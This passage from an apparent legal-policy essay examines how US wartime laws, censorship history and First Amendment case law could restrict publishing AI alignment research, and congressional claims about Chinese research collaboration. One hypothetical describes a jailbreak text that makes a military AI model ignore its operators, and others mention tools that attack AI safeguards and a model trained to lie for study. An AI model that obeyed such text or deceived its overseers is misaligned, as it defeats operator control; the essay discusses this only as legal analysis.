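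The Act defines "enemy" mainly by where people live. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023), anyone resident in the enemy nation's territory is an enemy, whatever their citizenship. In a declared war with China, an American postdoctoral researcher living in Shanghai would be an enemy. The definition includes occupied territory, so a computer scientist living in Taipei would also be an enemy if China occupied Taiwan. A Chinese doctoral student in Illinois would not be, unless the president extended the term by proclamation to Chinese citizens as a class.

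Two rules would affect research directly. The first bars Americans from trading with an enemy without a licence, and trading includes performing a contract and any commercial communication. The second makes it a crime to send any letter, book, plan, picture or other communication out of the country if the sender intends it to reach an enemy, directly or indirectly, unless the president has licensed it. The information does not have to be secret or useful in war. In a war with China, a professor who emailed a public preprint to a former student in Shanghai could face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for breaking IEEPA sanctions.

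The Berman Amendment would not help her. Congress added the same wording to the Trading with the Enemy Act, but only as a limit on the powers in "this section", the one that resembles IEEPA. The ban on communication is in a different section.

It is less clear whether the ban covers posting a paper online for everyone. A prosecutor could argue that the author knew Chinese laboratories read the server. Her lawyers would answer that she addressed the paper to the world and that the ban concerns messages meant for an enemy. They would probably have the better argument, since the prosecutor's reading would have made it a crime to publish an ordinary American newspaper that sold copies in neutral countries. But the government could discourage posting without winning a case, because the president can order a delay of up to 90 days while he investigates if he has reasonable cause to believe that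 someone is about to break the ban.

The president can also relax the Act by exempting classes of people or issuing general licences, so he could allow researchers to publish normally from the first day of a war. During the Second World War the government used the Act to seize German copyrights and license American reprints of German scientific journals. American laboratories could therefore keep reading published German research, though they needed a licence to send letters to Germany.

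The Act lets the president withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret until the war ends. This power adds little to the Invention Secrecy Act, whose orders already last through a war and for a year afterward. An inventor who obeys the order and offers the invention to the government can sue for compensation after receiving the patent.

In a declared war, the president could also use the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to detain or remove citizens of the enemy nation who are 14 or older and have not become US citizens. An invasion or "predatory incursion" can trigger the act too. It does not mention research, but in a conflict with China it might be the most disruptive of these laws for a laboratory with Chinese members.

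### The Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after entering the First World War, and most of it applies in peace as well as war. The original bill would have let the president prohibit publication of information during a war or threat of war, but Congress removed that provision (The Pittsburgh Press, *What turn may censorship take if U.S. enters war?*, 1941). The Act therefore punishes people after they disclose something, and gives no official the power to approve or block a paper.

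The Espionage Act's main sections cover information "relating to the national defense", which need not be classified. In wartime, someone who publishes or communicates defence information that might be useful to the enemy, intending the enemy to receive it, can face life imprisonment or death. Another section makes it a crime to knowingly publish classified information about codes and ciphers.

Open researchers have two good defences, because they normally lack the required intent and the information is usually public or does not come from the government. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent reports on the American aircraft industry to Germany. He had collected his facts from magazines, newspapers, trade fairs and conversations. Judge Learned Hand held that gathering information the government had never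 tried to keep secret was not espionage, even though Heine was sending it to the enemy's industry. An alignment paper built on public models and the team's own experiments is easier to defend than Heine's reports.

The Espionage Act is a real danger to researchers who have learned something from the government. A professor who tested a military AI system under contract and then described its weakness in a talk could be liable even if no one had marked the weakness secret. The espionage exception to the Berman Amendment would then apply, so a paper describing the weakness would also lose the amendment's protection.

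### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders if he finds this necessary for national defence, even without a war or a declared emergency. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

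The government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to remove restrictions that barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. He told Anthropic that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Act to compel its services as essential to national security. *The Orwell Card* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that he chose the label three days later. Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the label in March, said the two threats contradicted each other. Courts have since disagreed about the label, but because Hegseth did not use the Act, Lin did not have to decide whether it could force a company to change its product.

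The Defense Production Act can make people produce things, but it is poorly suited to stopping them from publishing. It excludes contracts of employment, so the president could not use it to order a professor to join a weapons project. It could still affect a laboratory indirectly. If a cloud company had to put the Pentagon's orders first, it might cancel a university's computing time, and an alignment group might wait months to run its experiments.

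The government can also use the Act to demand information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require companies training the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A similar order could require a university to hand over unpublished results. The researchers could still publish them, but officials would see them first and could then decide whether to restrict them under another law.

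### Censorship in the Second World War

The government began planning wartime censorship before it had the legal power to impose it. In June 1941 the Justice Department (1941) advised that a statute gave the president emergency control of radio, but none gave him control of cables. It thought he could control cable messages anyway, through the Army or Navy, if he judged it essential to national security. Opening sealed first-class letters was harder because statutes protected them. A modern president might claim the same inherent power over internet traffic, but would face privacy statutes passed since then.

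Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the *First War Powers Act, 1941*. Section 303 let the president censor mail, cable, radio and any other communication between the United States and a foreign country. Evading the censors, or using "any code or other device" to hide a message's meaning from them, could bring up to ten years in prison. Today, that rule would make it a crime to use encrypted messaging to get around the censors.

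President Franklin Roosevelt used the power the next day, issuing *Executive Order 8985* (1941), which created the Office of Censorship and gave its director "absolute discretion" over foreign communications. Roosevelt chose Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, as director. By August 1945 the office's watch list of people whose letters and cables examiners looked for held 16,117 names, according to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. A physicist writing to a colleague in neutral Sweden had to assume that a censor would read the letter.

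Inside the country, Price had no such power. Time magazine reported that his press rules covered 105 subjects and that he called them all "requests". In a wartime article reprinted in *America at war!*, Price told journalists that no agency could dictate what newspapers printed and that "all we can do is request". Radio was a partial exception, because the Office of Censorship could remove people it considered dangerous from foreign-language programmes, although its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) was generally voluntary.

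Some of the requests concerned science. Broadcasters were asked to avoid "formulas, processes or experiments connected with war production", as well as news of government stockpiles of uranium. In June 1943 Price sent a confidential note asking about 2,000 daily and 11,000 weekly newspapers and every radio station not to mention atomic fission, cyclotrons or heavy water, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). The note also revealed to thousands of editors which subjects worried the government. Scientific journals had their own voluntary system, which grew out of the 1940 screening of physics papers. Time observed that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

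Compliance was high. According to *Secrets of Victory*, Sweeney's history of the programme, no print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. Most Americans supported the war, and Price was a newspaperman asking other newspapermen to withhold only specific information. AI researchers might be less united in a war over Taiwan, and many of them are not American.

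The government also found it hard to punish publication. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed a story about the Battle of Midway suggesting that the Navy had known beforehand which ships were in the Japanese fleet, which might have revealed that it was reading Japanese codes. Officials considered prosecuting, and a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942) shows that they attached the press code as evidence. A grand jury declined to indict the paper after the Navy refused to explain the secret in court.

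#### Which powers have lapsed

The Office of Censorship closed in November 1945, and Congress repealed the section 303 censorship power in July 1947 (U.S. Code, 2011). The Trading with the Enemy Act still contains a censorship clause in nearly the same words, but it applies only "during the present war", which meant the First World War. Congress evidently did not think the clause covered later wars, since it passed section 303 in 1941. A president who wanted general censorship of foreign communications would therefore need a new act. Congress took less than two weeks to pass section 303 in 1941, but six months to pass the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917.

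A new law censoring foreign communications would restrict research more than the one in force in 1942 did. A physicist could then publish in an American journal while censors stopped copies at the border. Today a preprint posted in Boston can be read immediately in Beijing, so the government could not in practice censor foreign communications without also censoring online publication.

Since January 1942, section 706 of the Communications Act has let the president take over or close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, even if Congress has not declared war. Lawyers disagree about how far this power covers the internet. Closing a network or data centre would be a crude way to stop a paper, because it would also stop everything else on it.

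### Draft presidential emergency orders

The government keeps emergency orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign. The practice began under President Dwight Eisenhower as preparation for a nuclear attack. The documents are secret, and none of the current ones has become public. There were 56 in 2018, according to Justice Department records.

Other declassified papers describe some of the early drafts, which would have suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court), authorised mass detention and imposed censorship. In 1958 Eisenhower privately chose Theodore Koop, a CBS executive who had worked for Price during the war, to run an emergency censorship agency if one became necessary. In 2022 the Brennan Center for Justice obtained and published records from George W. Bush's presidential library. These show that officials revised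 the documents after the attacks of September 2001, and suggest that at least one document concerned control of communications under section 706.

It is unknown whether any draft mentions scientific publication. A draft cannot give the president a power that the Constitution and statutes deny him, so an order restricting research would still need to rely on IEEPA or another law. A draft would mainly let officials act faster. They could announce a complete set of restrictions within hours, and a university would have no chance to comment on the wording.

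### Russia's prosecutions of hypersonics researchers

A government at war can treat past openness as a crime, as Russia did after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its security services arrested three senior scientists from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, which studies flight at many times the speed of sound, and charged them with treason.

- Anatoly Maslov, arrested in June 2022, received 14 years in May 2024.
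- Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, arrested in August 2022, received 15 years in September 2024. The case against him reportedly concerned a 2017 conference in China, and he said that the information was freely available online.
- Valery Zvegintsev, the founder of one of the institute's laboratories, was arrested in April 2023. Reports linked his case to an article in an Iranian journal.

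In May 2023 their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute's own expert commission had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks and found nothing restricted in them. The colleagues feared that any article or conference report could now lead to a treason charge, and said they no longer understood how to do their jobs. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the letter against the prosecution's evidence. Still, the scientists apparently used the institute's system for clearing publications, and it did not protect them from prosecution.

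An American prosecutor would find this much harder, because he would have to convince a jury that the researcher had the intent the Espionage Act requires, and *Heine* makes public information a weak basis for a case. The resemblance is closer for university clearance, because an export office's memo that a paper is fundamental research does not bind the Justice Department. The memo is still worth keeping, because it helps show that the author did not break the law wilfully.

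### The statutes compared

| Statute | Trigger | Speed | Reach over a published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | President's proclamation | Same day | None; it only activates other laws |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Same day | Very little, because of the Berman Amendment; much more over joint work, payments and services |
| Trading with the Enemy Act | Declaration of war by Congress | Midnight after the declaration | Sending it to anyone in enemy territory needs a licence; posting it online is uncertain |
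| Espionage Act | None; heavier penalties in war | Months, through prosecution | Almost none if the information is public and did not come from the government |
| Defense Production Act | President's finding that national defence requires it | Days | None; it could take away computing time or demand unpublished results |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclamation of war or a threat of war | Same day | Could close a network, but cannot single out a paper |
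| Alien Enemies Act | Declared war or invasion | Days | None; it could remove foreign colleagues |
| Censorship of foreign communications | New act of Congress | Eleven days in 1941 | Could stop copies leaving the country, and so online posting |

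## What the courts would allow

A professor who challenged any of these restrictions in court would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, government bans on speech before publication. A general ban on alignment papers would probably fail even during a war, because the government could not show that most of them would do immediate harm. The government would have a better chance of defending a temporary order blocking one dangerous paper, and a better chance still of defending limits on code, model weights or private help to a foreign colleague.

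### From troopships to the Pentagon Papers

The rule against prior restraints comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a nuisance. A prosecutor had used the law against Jay Near's Minneapolis weekly, which had accused local officials of protecting gangsters.

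Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that the protection had limits. He wrote that no one would question that a government could prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". An enemy submarine commander can act on a sailing date at once, nobody can undo the resulting deaths, and no reader needs the date to judge the war. Hughes left open how far the exception extended beyond such cases.

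In June 1971, the Nixon administration went to court to stop the *New York Times* from continuing to print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Judges halted publication for 15 days before the Supreme Court let it resume, by six votes to three. Because American troops were still fighting in Vietnam, the case is the closest the Court has come to ruling on a prior restraint in wartime.

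The Court's joint opinion was a few paragraphs long, and each of the nine justices also wrote his own. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. William Brennan thought the government needed proof of something like a threat to a troopship at sea to get even a temporary order.

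Lawyers now treat Stewart's phrase as the test, and Mark and Scher present it as the Court's own, but only two justices signed the opinion it comes from. Members of the majority also relied partly on the lack of a statute authorising the ban, and a wartime Congress could pass one. Thurgood Marshall pointed out that Congress had refused in 1917 and 1957 to let the government ban publications of this kind. White also thought the lack of a statute important, and he suggested that the government could still prosecute the newspapers afterwards. An alignment researcher with a sensitive paper therefore has much better protection against a ban than against a later criminal charge.

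### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government did have a statute to rely on, the Atomic Energy Act, which allows injunctions to protect Restricted Data. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without access to classified files, had worked out from public sources and interviews how the parts of a hydrogen bomb fit together. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article about it.

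Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, barred publication in March. He accepted that the article would not let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, because it contained technical information that the public did not need for a debate about nuclear policy. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war.

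Warren's order stayed in force even after a researcher found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter that described the same design as the article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it binds no other judge.

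A wartime government would still quote the ruling in *United States v. Progressive*. Judge Warren applied Justice Stewart's test loosely, since a country helped by the article would have needed years to build a weapon. He evidently accepted that the possible disaster was remote because it would be so large, and a government lawyer could make the same argument about AI.

### How a judge would test an alignment paper

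Mark and Scher argue that enforcing a law that classified AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying a paper does not restrain its author until the government enforces the classification, for example by asking a judge to stop publication. The government would then have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known in 1979, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had shown AI causing comparable destruction. Their doubts that a secrecy law would survive in court are more persuasive because they want one to survive.

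The government has better evidence now. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption already in use, and few judges would dismiss those findings as speculation. But only a small part of alignment research resembles working attacks on encryption.

In a war, the government's lawyers would argue that Hughes wrote his exception for this situation. If Congress had passed a new secrecy law, they would add that it supplied the authority White and Marshall found missing in 1971. They would also ask the judge to defer to officials who had seen the intelligence, citing the Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok ruling.

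In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's forecast that China might use the app to gather data on Americans, without requiring proof that it had done so. But they treated the law as a rule about data collection, not about what people said on the app, and stressed that their decision was narrow. Banning a paper because of its findings would restrict speech based on its content. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to such restrictions, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

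Suppose the United States is at war with China and the Air Force plans missions with a commercial AI model. A team at a Michigan university finds a short text that makes the model ignore its operators, and intends to post it the next day. The government asks a court for a 30-day order barring publication of only that text and the method for producing it, while engineers repair the model. A judge would probably grant it, because the enemy could use the text immediately, people could die, and the order would end once the model was repaired.

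The government would have a much weaker case against a paper by the same team on how to detect deception in AI models generally. To show harm, it would have to argue that Chinese engineers would read the paper, use it to build better systems, and deploy them before the war ended. Each step is possible, but the harm would not be direct or immediate. The team could also show that similar work was already in print and that American companies needed the method to check their own models. A judge who followed the Pentagon Papers decision should refuse to block publication, but one who reasoned like Warren might block it for a few months.

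The government could require authors to get a licence before they publish, instead of going to court over each paper. The Supreme Court requires licensing systems for speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government must justify any refusal. The Commerce Department's export licensing has neither a binding deadline nor ordinary court review, so a university could challenge an export licence requirement for academic papers on procedural grounds alone.

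### Code and model weights

The best-known case on publishing code is less useful than many researchers think. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A district judge agreed with him that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority found that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no access to a court.

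The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never happened. Mark and Scher treat the opinion as persuasive but do not mention the withdrawal. A lawyer can use the two judges' reasoning but cannot cite their opinion as precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence to export it electronically. The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts should consider what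 the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

The second half of that ruling has since mattered more. Mark and Scher list cases in which courts upheld limits on software for copying DVDs and printing guns, and one in which a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor software. Judges in such cases usually regard the rule as aimed at what the software does, so they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important government interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest.

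A wartime rule against posting programs that automatically attack the safeguards on AI models might well pass this test, even if the paper describing the attack stayed online. The university's best argument would be that the rule achieved nothing, since an AI coding tool can often rebuild such a program from a clear description. That argument is risky because the government might respond by trying to restrict the description too.

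Model weights have weaker protection than source code. Mark and Scher argue that training algorithms are expressive because people write them in readable languages and discuss them with each other. They consider weights functional because only machines read them and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*, but the panel left that question open because the case concerned only source code.

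The argument that model weights are not protected speech is stronger for a company's chatbot than for alignment research. Interpretability researchers study particular weights and publish findings about them, often using models small enough for another team to check the results by hand. A team that trains a small model to lie, then publishes it with a paper on how to catch the lie, is using the weights as evidence. A judge might protect those weights and still uphold a licence requirement for a very large model that an enemy could use immediately. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so neither side could be confident of winning.

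### Private help to a foreign colleague

The government is most likely to win when it restricts what an American does for a particular foreigner. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American human-rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. The State Department lists the party as a terrorist organisation, and a federal statute made it a crime to give such groups training or expert advice. The Supreme Court accepted that the teaching was speech but upheld the ban, six votes to three.

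Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help could free a group's other resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. He did not require the government to prove that the teaching at issue would lead to an attack. The Court upheld the ban partly because it covered only help coordinated with a listed group. People could still write or speak in the group's favour independently, and Roberts warned that a ban on independent speech might be unconstitutional.

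Government lawyers had drawn a similar line decades earlier. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional when officials used them to stop private scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas. In 1981 it advised that the government could control technical help that Americans gave directly to foreign arms producers. The Ninth Circuit had accepted such controls in principle in 1978, in a case about a company that helped a French firm make missile parts. But it ordered a new trial because the company had broken the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the information was meant for a prohibited use.

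A professor who advised engineers at a Chinese military laboratory during a war would therefore almost certainly lose, even if all her advice was in her published papers. A joint paper with a civilian university in Shanghai is a closer case. The government would argue that the Chinese co-author learns much more from months of collaboration than from reading the result, a concern the Corson panel had about Soviet visitors. The professor would argue that both authors intend to publish everything, and that a computer science department is not a terrorist group. In wartime a judge would probably uphold a ban on the collaboration as long as the professor could still publish her own work.

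She would have a stronger claim to receive her colleague's papers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

Private sharing also carries the clearest risk of prison. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project. A jury convicted him in 2008, he received a four-year sentence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2011. His appeal concerned whether the rules covered the data and whether he had broken them wilfully, not free speech. An American alignment team that tells a foreign member about unpublished fundamental research is much safer, because the export rules don't cover those results. If Commerce narrowed the exclusion,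 that conversation could become an offence, and the precedents would favour the government.

### Academics who work for the government

The government has more power over its own employees' speech than over other people's, and many academics are government employees because they teach at military academies or state universities. A dispute at the US Military Academy at West Point shows how much protection their speech keeps.

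In February 2025 West Point began requiring faculty to get a department head's approval before publishing, giving a talk or posting online in their own field if they mentioned the academy. Tim Bakken, a civilian who had taught law there since 2000, sued on behalf of the civilian professors. Judge Cathy Seibel blocked the rule for them on 26 May 2026.

In *Opinion & Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Motion to Dismiss*, Seibel (2026) explained that public employees usually have no First Amendment protection for what they say as part of their jobs, but that several appeals courts, including hers, exempt professors' teaching and scholarship. Where the exemption applies, the judge weighs the professors' interest in speaking, and the public's interest in hearing them, against the employer's needs. Because the academy's rule restricted a whole category of speech in advance, the academy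 had to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rule would directly reduce them.

The academy could not justify the rule. It argued, among other things, that reviewing papers let it publicise good scholarship, which would attract better cadets and eventually produce better officers. Seibel thought that merely reciting this chain of inferences showed how weak it was. She wrote that professors could give notice of their publications and add a disclaimer, and that Bakken objected to neither. She also found that the rule lacked clear standards, and suspected that its real purpose was to bring faculty into line with the president's views.

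The academy had asked for the deference that courts give to military judgment. Seibel gave it little, because the rule covered English and mathematics as much as tactics and had no plausible effect on operations. An alignment researcher at a military school might have a weaker case, because the Army could more plausibly argue that a paper on the failures of an AI system it uses in combat would affect operations, and in a war it would have real harms to cite.

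Seibel also distinguished the academy's older rule that faculty must clear works containing official Defense Department information, and she regarded limits on sharing confidential information learned on the job as an ordinary condition of employment. Under her reasoning, a civilian professor could publish a theory of AI deception without approval but would still have to clear test results from an Army system.

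The ruling does not cover West Point's military faculty, and no other court has to follow it. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland and Virginia, treated a challenge to a similar rule for immigration judges as a dispute over working conditions, which Congress sends to civil-service agencies first. Seibel disagreed with that decision, but it could still delay a suit by a professor at the Naval Academy in Annapolis. Scientists at federal laboratories who are not professors may not get the academic exemption.

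### Losing with a good case

Researchers with the law on their side can still lose what they sued to protect, usually because the courts take too long. An alignment result might be obsolete before a judge heard the first argument. The *New York Times* got its answer in 15 days, but few plaintiffs get one that quickly. Bakken waited eight months after he sued, and the rule had already been in force for seven months by then. The Humanitarian Law Project sued in 1998 and received its final answer in 2010.

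An initial court victory may not settle much. In September 2025 a court ruled that the government's freeze on more than $2.2 billion of Harvard University's research grants was unconstitutional. Lawyers were still arguing the appeal in November 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts*. The government also appealed the August 2026 ruling against deporting foreign students for their speech, Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* reports.

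Deference to the military can also keep a policy in force while it is being challenged. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended an order that had blocked the Pentagon's restrictions on transgender troops, because the trial judge had not deferred enough to the defence secretary. The appeals court ruled against the policy the following June, finding that the Pentagon's stated reason was a pretext, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Dealt Humiliating Blow in Woke War*. A research ban could remain in force for a similar period before a court rejected it.

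Secret evidence also puts challengers at a disadvantage. In the *Progressive* case the government filed part of its evidence under seal. The editors could not read it because they had refused security clearances, which would have required them to keep quiet about the subject of their article. In the TikTok case the government also offered classified material that the company's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court decided the case without it, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased it had done so. A lower court might rely on such evidence in the first days of a war.

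Secret evidence helps the government win a quick order against a paper, but it can make the government reluctant to prosecute the author later. Mark and Scher note that officials often discipline leakers internally because a public trial might reveal more secrets.

A researcher who publishes in defiance of an export rule can argue at her trial that the rule is unlawful, but if she defies a court order, she can usually be jailed for contempt even if the order was wrong. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1963 civil-rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, illustrate the difference. The Court overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who marched without the permit that a city ordinance required, because the ordinance was unconstitutional. But it upheld the jail sentences of ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had marched despite a judge's order without first asking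 a court to lift it.

Few people would risk prosecution to post a preprint when the export laws carry sentences of up to 20 years. A researcher can avoid that risk by suing first, as the Humanitarian Law Project did, but she must show a credible threat of prosecution. Her suit could also end without a ruling if the government withdraws the restriction, as happened in the 2026 suit over access to Anthropic's models.

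A university may give in to government pressure before a professor can challenge it in court. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private university that tells a professor to take down a paper has at most broken its contract with her. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private organisations into suppressing speech on their behalf. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it ruled against plaintiffs who had sued over officials' pressure on social media companies, because they could not trace their harm to the government. A professor would need evidence that an official had threatened the university, and the university might not want to give it to her.

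Fear can also persist after a court victory. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Judgment*, which Seibel signed on 8 September 2026, made her order against West Point's rule permanent. The government agreed to this without admitting fault and kept its right to appeal. Bakken said afterwards that colleagues were still afraid to talk to him, according to WAMC's *Judge rules in favor of West Point law professor suing academy* (2026). He also accused the academy of disciplining him in retaliation, according to The Daily Record's *West Point won’t fight ban on school policy limiting professors’ speech* (2026).

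In October the *Washington Post* reported that West Point was still reviewing civilian professors' requests to speak at outside events, now citing a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *West Point yönetiminin mahkeme kararına rağmen konuşmaları incelediği iddia edildi*, a Turkish summary of the story, adds that the academy said it was obeying both the court's order and the department's directives. If the report is right, professors who won their case against the earlier approval rule would have to sue again to challenge this one.

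## Arguments for narrowing and for keeping the exclusion

A restriction that would survive in court may still be bad policy. Few people in the current debate want to abolish the exclusion. The main disagreement is over American scientists' joint research with Chinese universities, especially those with military ties. A newer argument, made mainly about AI, is that some findings are too useful to a rival to publish.

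### The case for narrowing

The fullest statement of this case is the House Select Committee on China's *CCP on the Quad* (2024), which the committee's Republican staff wrote with colleagues on the House education committee. It accepts that NSDD-189 suits most fields but objects to applying it to technologies with both civil and military uses, where a project produces much practical knowledge that never reaches the published paper. The committee's 2025 report *From Ph.D. to PLA* (People's Liberation Army) lists what a partner gains privately, including raw data, use of the laboratory and early sight of new capabilities. On this view, publication does not put everyone on an equal footing, because a co-author learns more than a reader does, and sooner.

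The committee's historical example is a 1950 agreement under which tens of thousands of Chinese students, scientists and technicians trained in Soviet universities and defence laboratories. Many of them later worked on China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. This is good evidence that training abroad can build a military. But the Soviet Union was deliberately strengthening an ally, and American universities do not give visitors access to weapons laboratories.

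The staff also found the rules inconsistent. Tianjin University is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, so an American exporter needs a licence to send it certain goods. Yet in 2024 a professor could use federal money to develop more advanced technology with the same university, because the results would be fundamental research. The Pentagon and NSF funding bans have since closed much of this gap, but it remains for privately funded projects.

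The committee also argues that the line between basic science and military use has faded. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government directs civilian universities and companies to support its armed forces. John Moolenaar told a hearing in July that this policy "erases the distinction between civilian and military innovation" (*Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, 2026). JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, partly agrees. It wrote in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) that academic research is now closer to application than in the 1980s, and that China's military priorities and its limits on outgoing information may severely reduce the benefits of working with Chinese institutions. In April 2023, for example, China's main academic database cut off about 1,600 institutions outside the mainland from some of its material.

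The strongest evidence of actual harm in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, is a document the committee attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body. According to the report, the document credits a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor with leading China to new materials and technologies for advanced weapons. The professor had worked on Pentagon-funded research for more than a decade. Officials may exaggerate when they praise a foreign partner, but a Chinese source describing a military benefit is much better evidence of harm than a co-authored paper.

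A better-known case is less clear. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with Air Force money built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that bent microwaves around an object. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student in the laboratory, encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, which the faculty approved, and allegedly gave that laboratory proprietary research. In 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of similar materials for stealth uses. The committee thinks these materials probably went into the J-20 fighter. If the allegation is true, Liu shared unpublished material. The case therefore supports closer supervision of joint projects more than limits on papers.

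### What the committee counted

Investigators for the House Select Committee on China searched for papers that acknowledged money from a federal department and listed an author at a Chinese institution. They then checked which of those institutions had links to China's military or defence industry. *Containment Breach*, the committee's report on the Energy Department, also drew on grant records, Chinese-language sources and briefings from officials.

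| Source of funding | Papers with Chinese co-authors | Of these, linked to China's defence sector |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2014 to 2024 | 8,829 | More than 2,000 |
| Pentagon, June 2023 to June 2025 | About 1,400 | More than 700 |
| Energy Department | About 4,350 | More than half |

Moolenaar presented the Energy Department figures at the July hearing. He also said *Fox in the Henhouse* had identified about 2,400 papers, but the figure in the published report is about 1,400. He did not explain the difference.

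The committee counts military universities and weapons laboratories as defence-linked, but also about 60 universities that a Chinese defence agency helps to supervise. These include Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most famous universities. With a definition that broad, a large share of any serious collaboration with China will count as defence-linked.

The label "strategic technology" is broad too. The 2024 staff sorted the 8,829 Pentagon-funded papers into 16 fields, and none fell outside them. Hypersonic flight accounts for 17 papers and nuclear and high-energy physics for 31, while biology and biotechnology account for 1,759 and renewable energy for 224. AI and autonomy, which would include most alignment work, accounts for 695, or about 8 per cent.

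*Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on China, identifies 21 high-risk institutes that American universities run with Chinese ones. Committee staff opened inquiries into nine institutes, eight of which closed. The staff also used public sources to identify nearly 150 other partnerships with institutions linked to China's military and defence industry. Georgia Tech contributed only $28,000 of the more than $8.5 million in start-up money for its institute in Shenzhen. This is good evidence of who could influence the institute, but it does not establish that military knowledge passed through it. Many of these institutes mainly teach Chinese undergraduates.

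These counts do not measure whether a paper changed a military capability. A shared byline does not show who taught whom, or whether the Chinese coauthors learned anything they could not have read in the published article. In 2024 the staff closely examined only a small sample of the papers, and concluded that Pentagon-funded research had "likely" strengthened China's military.

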